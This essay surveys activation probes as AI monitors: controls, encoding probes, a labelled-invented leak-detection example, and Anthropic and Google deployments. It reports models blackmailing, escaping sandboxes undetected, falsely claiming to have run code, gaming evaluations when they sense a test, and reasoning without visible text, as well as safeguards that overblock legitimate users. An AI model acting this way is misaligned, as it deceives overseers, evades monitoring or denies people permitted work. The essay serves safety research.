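Steering with a direction unrelated to a behaviour can still change that behaviour. Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* that a team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated some of Anthropic's steering experiments on GLM-5, using a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail. Directions built from unrelated contrasts, such as the placement of books, changed the rate of blackmail just as much as directions meant to suppress the model's awareness of being tested.

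Directions from unrelated contrasts make a better control than random directions. In Fayyazi and colleagues' experiments, a random direction disrupted every turn the agents took. A harm direction that changes an agent's choices but leaves it working will look specific by comparison, but so might any direction derived from ordinary text.

Interventions are more convincing when a hypothesis predicts a particular pattern of changes. Geiger and colleagues studied a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Dancing implies moving, and negation reverses the implication, so *not* moving implies *not* dancing. They wrote down a simple procedure that finds how the two words are related and reverses the relation if the sentence contains "not". If the model works this way, changing its internal record of the relation should change its answer in a way that depends on whether "not"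 is present. The model's behaviour under intervention matched the procedure on large subsets of the examples, which would be unlikely if the interventions had only disrupted the model in a general way.

### Predicting the activations from the labels

An encoding probe reverses the usual prediction and estimates the activation h from several labels at once:

h ≈ b + T·topic + W·wording + J·harm + C·compliance

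Here b is a constant vector, and T, W, J and C are weights that the researcher fits. The researcher measures how much of the variation in the activations the full set of labels leaves unexplained, then refits the probe without one label and measures again. The increase in unexplained variation is what that label contributes beyond the others.

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, used an encoding probe on a speech model. Leaving out the speech sounds increased the unexplained variation more than leaving out the speaker did, even though ordinary probes identified the speaker more accurately (94.5%) than the speech sound (70.3%). How accurately a probe reads a feature is therefore a poor guide to how much of the activation that feature accounts for.

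A small contribution does not show that a variable is unimportant, however. A variable can account for very little of the variation and still control the model's behaviour. Arditi and colleagues, for example, stopped models refusing by removing one direction among thousands. Shen and colleagues warn that a variable's measured contribution depends on how much detail the researcher uses to describe it. Fifty topic categories therefore have an advantage over one yes-or-no label for harm. If every request about malware in the data is harmful, a regression cannot separate the effect of malware from the effect of harm.

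### Rules for drawing conclusions

In November 2026, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argued that researchers have become much better at finding things inside models than at working out what the findings show. They proposed a set of principles, based partly on the history of neuroscience. For a harm probe, these amount to six questions:

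- Does the result depend on the layer, token or measure the researcher chose?
- Is a single direction the right thing to look for, or is the information spread across many?
- Does the model use the information, or can it only be read?
- If changing the direction changes behaviour, what does the direction actually do?
- How does it work together with the rest of the model to produce the behaviour?
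- Does the explanation hold under other conditions and in other models?

Zebra finches illustrate the fourth question. Temporarily silencing one brain region stops a finch from singing, but a finch with permanent damage to the same region recovers its song. The sudden silencing also disrupted regions downstream, so its effect overstated the silenced region's role in singing. Removing an attention component from a language model can instead understate that component's role, because later components partly compensate.

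The principles help developers match claims to evidence, but they don't include a standard for how strong the evidence must be, such as how far a probe should outperform a text baseline. They would still rule out the common mistake of inferring that a model intends harm just because a probe predicts its harmful output.

### One invented probe, test by test

The results in this example are made up. An agent handles a company's email and sometimes sends a confidential file to an outsider without permission. A probe reads the activation just before each tool call and predicts whether the call will be such a leak. On 1,000 calls, of which 200 are leaks, the probe's pooled AUROC is 0.95. The developer sets a threshold that catches 80% of leaks.

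1. Of the 800 harmless calls, 600 come from tasks with no confidential file. The probe separates leaks from these with an AUROC of 0.99, but from the other 200 with an AUROC of 0.83. The pooled figure is the average, (600 × 0.99 + 200 × 0.83)/800 = 0.95. Much of the probe's success comes from recognising tasks that involve confidential files. Topic in that broad sense can't explain the 0.83.

2. The developer runs the controls on the calls that involve confidential files. On tasks left out of training, the AUROC is 0.78. Probes refitted to labels shuffled within tasks score between 0.42 and 0.58. A text classifier scores 0.74, and adding the activations raises this to 0.81, with a 95% interval for the gain of 0.02 to 0.12. A nuisance probe for "the next call sends an email" scores 0.62. The probe has therefore found something that generalises to new tasks and that this text classifier misses.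 A better text classifier might find it too.

3. The developer samples 100 calls from each of 60 starting points. At 15 of these points, between 20 and 80 of the calls are leaks, and the probe's score rises with the number of leaks. It evidently tracks how likely a leak is, even when the agent hasn't settled on one. A probe that detected only settled plans would have given all 15 points low scores.

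4. The developer adds a contract that allows the outsider to have the file. The agent sends it with and without the contract, and the AUROC for telling forbidden sends from permitted ones is 0.53, with an interval of 0.46 to 0.60. There is no sign that the probe reads a judgement that the act is wrong. The developer should stop describing it as a detector of *unauthorised* sends.

5. In 40 cases the agent mistypes the address and nothing leaves the company. The probe flags 31 of them (78%), about the same as for successful leaks, but only 30% of calls in the same tasks that attempt nothing of the kind. It follows the attempt more than the outcome, as both disposition and intent would predict.

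6. The developer renames the file "holiday rota" and deletes the word "confidential" everywhere, but leaves the contents alone. The probe catches 72% of leaks instead of 80%. It doesn't depend much on the file's name or the word "confidential", though it may still depend on the contents.

7. A fake server error stops the agent's first attempt. The agent tries again within five turns in 60 of 100 runs. In 100 further runs, the developer puts the agent in the same situation but deletes its earlier reasoning, and it tries in 54. The difference of 6 points has a standard error of 7, so there is no good evidence that a plan persisted in the reasoning. The situation may be enough to make the agent try again.

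8. Adding the probe's direction raises the share of calls that are leaks from 20% to 46%. Ten directions from unrelated contrasts raise it to as much as 44%. Removing the probe's direction leaves the share at 19%, but a refitted probe works as well as before, so the information is still there. Neither result shows that the agent uses what the probe reads.

The developer can now say that the probe detects when this agent is likely to try to send a confidential file outside the company, whether or not it has permission. To call the probe a detector of harmful intent, the developer would need evidence of a persistent plan and of a judgement that the act is wrong. Tests 4 and 7 were meant to provide this evidence but did not.

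## When does it matter which of these a monitor reads?

What a monitor has to read depends on what its operator does with the score. If the developer of the email probe wants to keep confidential files inside the company, the probe only has to predict when one is about to leave, and doesn't have to detect harmful intent. Most of the probes that AI companies have deployed so far have a different aim, which is to keep dangerous information from users.

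### Keeping dangerous information from users

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations from every layer at each token while the model writes. The team trained the probe on labels from a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that they had fine-tuned to classify how harmful a whole exchange is, including the reply, so the probe learned to imitate a judgement about text.

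When the probe's score passes a threshold, the software sends the exchange to a second classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to refuse. Anthropic ran the system on live traffic for a month, up to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system refused 0.05%. Users would not have tolerated a system that blocked everything the probe flagged, but a false alarm at this stage only uses extra computation.

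The training method also suits this purpose. An exchange that opens with harmless chemistry and ends with instructions for a weapon has the single label "harmful", and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring the opening as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so it can give the opening a low score and a high score only once harmful text appears. Training therefore does little to make the probe predict harm, which is fine for a monitor that can cut off a reply halfway through.

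Google DeepMind's probes read only the user's prompt. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained them on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash to separate requests for help with cyberattacks, which security experts had chosen and labelled, from benign prompts. In setting the threshold, the team gave false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks. False alarms on benign security questions got less than half the weight of missed attacks. These are the error rates of the probe they selected, and of Gemini 2.5 Flash when asked to classify the same prompts:

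| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on benign security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms on benign conversations about security | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Missed short attack requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks that develop over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
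| Missed attacks rewritten as part of a story | 42.5% | 20.7% |

On short requests, the probe flags 91.4% of attacks, 6.7% of benign security questions and 0.7% of ordinary prompts. A flag therefore favours an attack over an ordinary prompt by a likelihood ratio of about 130, but over a benign security question by only about 14. A probe that read only the topic would flag attacks and benign security questions at the same rate, so this one reads something more. However, the two sets weren't matched pairs, and differences in phrasing may account for part of the gap between their rates.

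A simpler linear probe, which averaged its scores over every token, missed 99% of the attacks hidden in very long prompts, some about a million tokens long. If 100 tokens of an attack each scored +5 and 900,000 tokens of ordinary code each scored −1, the average would still be almost −1. The selected probe takes the highest score among short windows of text, and it missed 3% of the attacks.

In this set-up, a score above the threshold triggers a safeguard instead of a normal reply. The team got a lower overall error by relying on the score only when it was very high or very low and sending the other prompts, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the error bars were wide. Google has used the findings to deploy probes in the public versions of Gemini.

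The probe from McKenzie and colleagues is a research prototype trained to detect high-stakes text, a broader category than harmful text. GPT-4o wrote the training texts and rated how much was at stake in each, so a request for medical advice can count as high-stakes without being harmful. A flag therefore justifies a closer look but seldom a refusal. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probe nor most of the language models they tested could work alone where false alarms directly affect users.

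The proposed system sends the conversations whose probe scores are closest to the median to a language model, then averages the probe's score with the language model's. This worked on test data in which half the conversations were high-stakes, so the median fell between the two groups. If only 1% of live conversations were high-stakes, the median would fall among ordinary ones, and the system would send those to the language model. An operator would have to use real traffic to choose which scores to escalate.

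#### The cost to legitimate experts

A monitor meant to block information can use a plain topic detector as its first stage. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's system begins with a classifier that decides only whether the content relates to biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a similar design for cybersecurity. A probe screens all traffic and escalates whatever it flags as "cyber related" to a language model, whose judgment and the probe's score together determine whether to block the exchange. On most interfaces, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests.

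The second stage can distinguish an attack from a history lesson, but not a professional from a criminal who asks for the same thing. Anthropic acknowledges this about penetration testing, in which companies pay people to break into their systems. Whether the work is legitimate depends on who does it and under what authorisation. Anthropic therefore aims to block such requests for everyone using Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access. It also blocks some requests that are probably innocent, as a "safety margin".

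Overblocking has caused considerable problems for legitimate users. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. An update in August cut biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%, but left virology, toxicology and molecular design among the blocked subjects. Safeguards can also affect people outside these fields. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), the blogger paddo points to a footnote in which Anthropic attributes a 5.1-point loss on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, to cyber safeguards that fired on tasks with no cyber content.

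A better probe could reduce false alarms caused by keywords, but not those that depend on who is asking. Anthropic addresses the second kind by checking the user. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos.

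### Stopping an agent's next act

A monitor for dangerous content can miss a harmful act. For example, when an agent deletes backups to free up disk space, neither the request nor the command has to mention anything dangerous. To catch this, the monitor has to predict the act, or at least recognise it before it takes effect.

If a probe predicts that an agent is about to send a file outside the company, ordinary software can check whether the recipient is allowed to see it, so the monitor doesn't have to read whether the agent believes the act is forbidden. It doesn't have to read intent either, because an agent that follows an attacker's planted instructions in good faith does the same damage as one that means harm.

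How accurate the prediction must be depends on what a mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the next act is harmful, H the cost of letting a harmful act through and C the cost of stopping a harmless one. Stopping is worthwhile when

pH > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (C + H)

If an interruption wastes ten minutes and a harmful act takes 20 hours to repair, the threshold for interrupting is 10/1,210, or about 0.8%. The invented probe for intent was right in 1.6% of its alarms, so an alarm from it would justify an interruption. But applying the rule requires a probability, and AUROC measures only ranking. Halving every probability a probe outputs would leave its AUROC unchanged but make the operator stop too few acts.

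Instead of predicting the command, an operator can also let the agent write it, then hold it and inspect it before it runs. A probe that predicts an overwrite just before the agent writes the command gains only a few seconds over this. It would be more useful when the command doesn't reveal what it will do, as when an agent runs a script it wrote earlier, but most of the overwrites that Sarfati's probe missed were indirect ones like that. A probe takes much less compute than a language model that reads every command, so its best use may be to choose which commands to inspect closely.

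Reading the commands is becoming less reliable, however. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. The 45% figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor had no access to activations, so it is unknown how many of the escapes a probe would have caught.

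### Accusing a model of bad intent

A content probe detects that an exchange is harmful, and an action probe detects that the model is about to act. Neither shows the model's reason for acting, and an accusation of bad intent depends on that reason. The accusation also has to persuade people who didn't build the probe, because the likely responses, such as withdrawing a model or spending far more on safety, are expensive.

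*To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that evidence from a model's internals alone will seldom prompt strong action, and that the evidence must rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand. Suppose a model has learned to report honestly what it expects, and it reports that an action will have terrible consequences that are unlikely to be an accident. People study the action but, even with help, can't see how it would do any damage. The essay doubts that the report would persuade decision-makers, even if the method for getting honest reports had strong support in theory and experiment. The same would apply to a deception probe that fires more often when researchers give the model a fake chance to escape.

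This is a prediction about what will convince people, and it could be wrong. People do act on some evidence they can't check themselves, such as a DNA match, but laboratories can measure how often a DNA test errs on samples of known origin. Researchers have no comparable set of models known to have formed a bad plan by themselves, so they can't measure how often a probe for intent would catch one. A sceptic would therefore be right to discount the probe's alarms, which makes Redwood Research's case stronger than an argument from psychology alone.

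The essay allows an important exception. If researchers could read malign reasoning from a model's activations, and that reasoning also predicted what the model did, the combination might be enough. Internal evidence can help in less direct ways as well:

- A probe can lead investigators to harmful behaviour they would otherwise have missed, even if most of its alarms are false.
- It can support one explanation of an act over another, such as sabotage over a mistake.
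- Researchers can use a sufficiently robust detector to develop ways of preventing misalignment.
- Staff who find the evidence convincing can take extra precautions, even if nobody else does.

For the first use, Redwood Research warns that investigators who try hard enough may be able to find inputs that make any model look bad, so they must be open about how hard they searched.

Anthropic's work on Mythos 5.1 includes an example of the second use. The model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and produced two versions. It had no way to run code, but reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". At those tokens, a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into written descriptions, produced the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". The model's behaviour already shows that the claim was false. The description is evidence that it wasn't an honest mistake,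 although such descriptions can contain errors.

Anthropic found other patterns in the same investigation, including two that involved wrongdoing. The model described some acts as routine while appearing to represent them as wrong, and it seemed to have settled on some harmful acts before reasoning about them. Anthropic didn't treat any of these patterns as a sign of significant misalignment. This is roughly what Redwood Research would predict, though Anthropic may have just judged the behaviour to be minor. The investigators worked from transcripts that behaviour monitors had flagged, mostly from an early version of the model, so it is unclear how selective these readings are.

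#### Before the act, and without written reasoning

The strongest argument for using internal evidence is that evidence from behaviour may come too late. If people wait for a model to do something plainly terrible, the harm will have happened at least once before they respond, unless it happens in a test. Redwood Research also concedes that a capable model could do harm too subtle for people to recognise even afterwards. Its argument implies that nobody could convincingly accuse such a model, but not that the model would be safe.

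Written reasoning has given some warning, but it may not continue to do so. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically have one AI model review another's actions and reasoning text. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties this review depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In one test that 凤凰网科技 describes, GPT-6 Astra wrote no steps and still solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models were limited to problems that would take about six minutes. Such a model could also work out part of a harmful plan without leaving any text to read.

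Even when an agent writes no reasoning, its computation has to pass through the activations, and Sarfati's probe still predicted overwrites well in that case. So a probe is useful when there is no written reasoning to read, at least for acts that researchers have examples of. This strengthens the case for using probes to stop acts and to decide what to investigate, but researchers still lack examples of bad intent.

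Internal evidence can also change how far we should trust good behaviour in a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's internal readings suggested Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a real choice, in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. If a model behaves well because it thinks it is being tested, its good record is weak evidence about how it will behave in use. Cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. One way to find out would be to make the scenarios less like tests and see whether the model behaves differently.

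Redwood Research suggests that a company could commit in advance, perhaps in a binding contract, to respond when a particular signal appears inside the model, so that it wouldn't have to convince everybody after an alarm. Sceptics might agree if they expected the signal never to appear. The parties would still have to agree beforehand how many false alarms to accept, and they could measure the false-alarm rate only on models they all already considered safe.
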